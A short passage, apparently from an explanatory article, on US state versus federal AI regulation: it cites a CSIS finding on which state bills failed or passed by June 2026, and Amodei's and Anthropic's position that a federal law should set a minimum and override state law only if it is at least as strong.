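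States have gone further than Congress, but mostly with modest laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that by June 2026 the strictest state bills had failed, while bills that matched what companies already do had become law. Some politicians want a federal law to replace the state ones. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Under Anthropic's June proposal, Congress would override state law only if the federal system were at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures.
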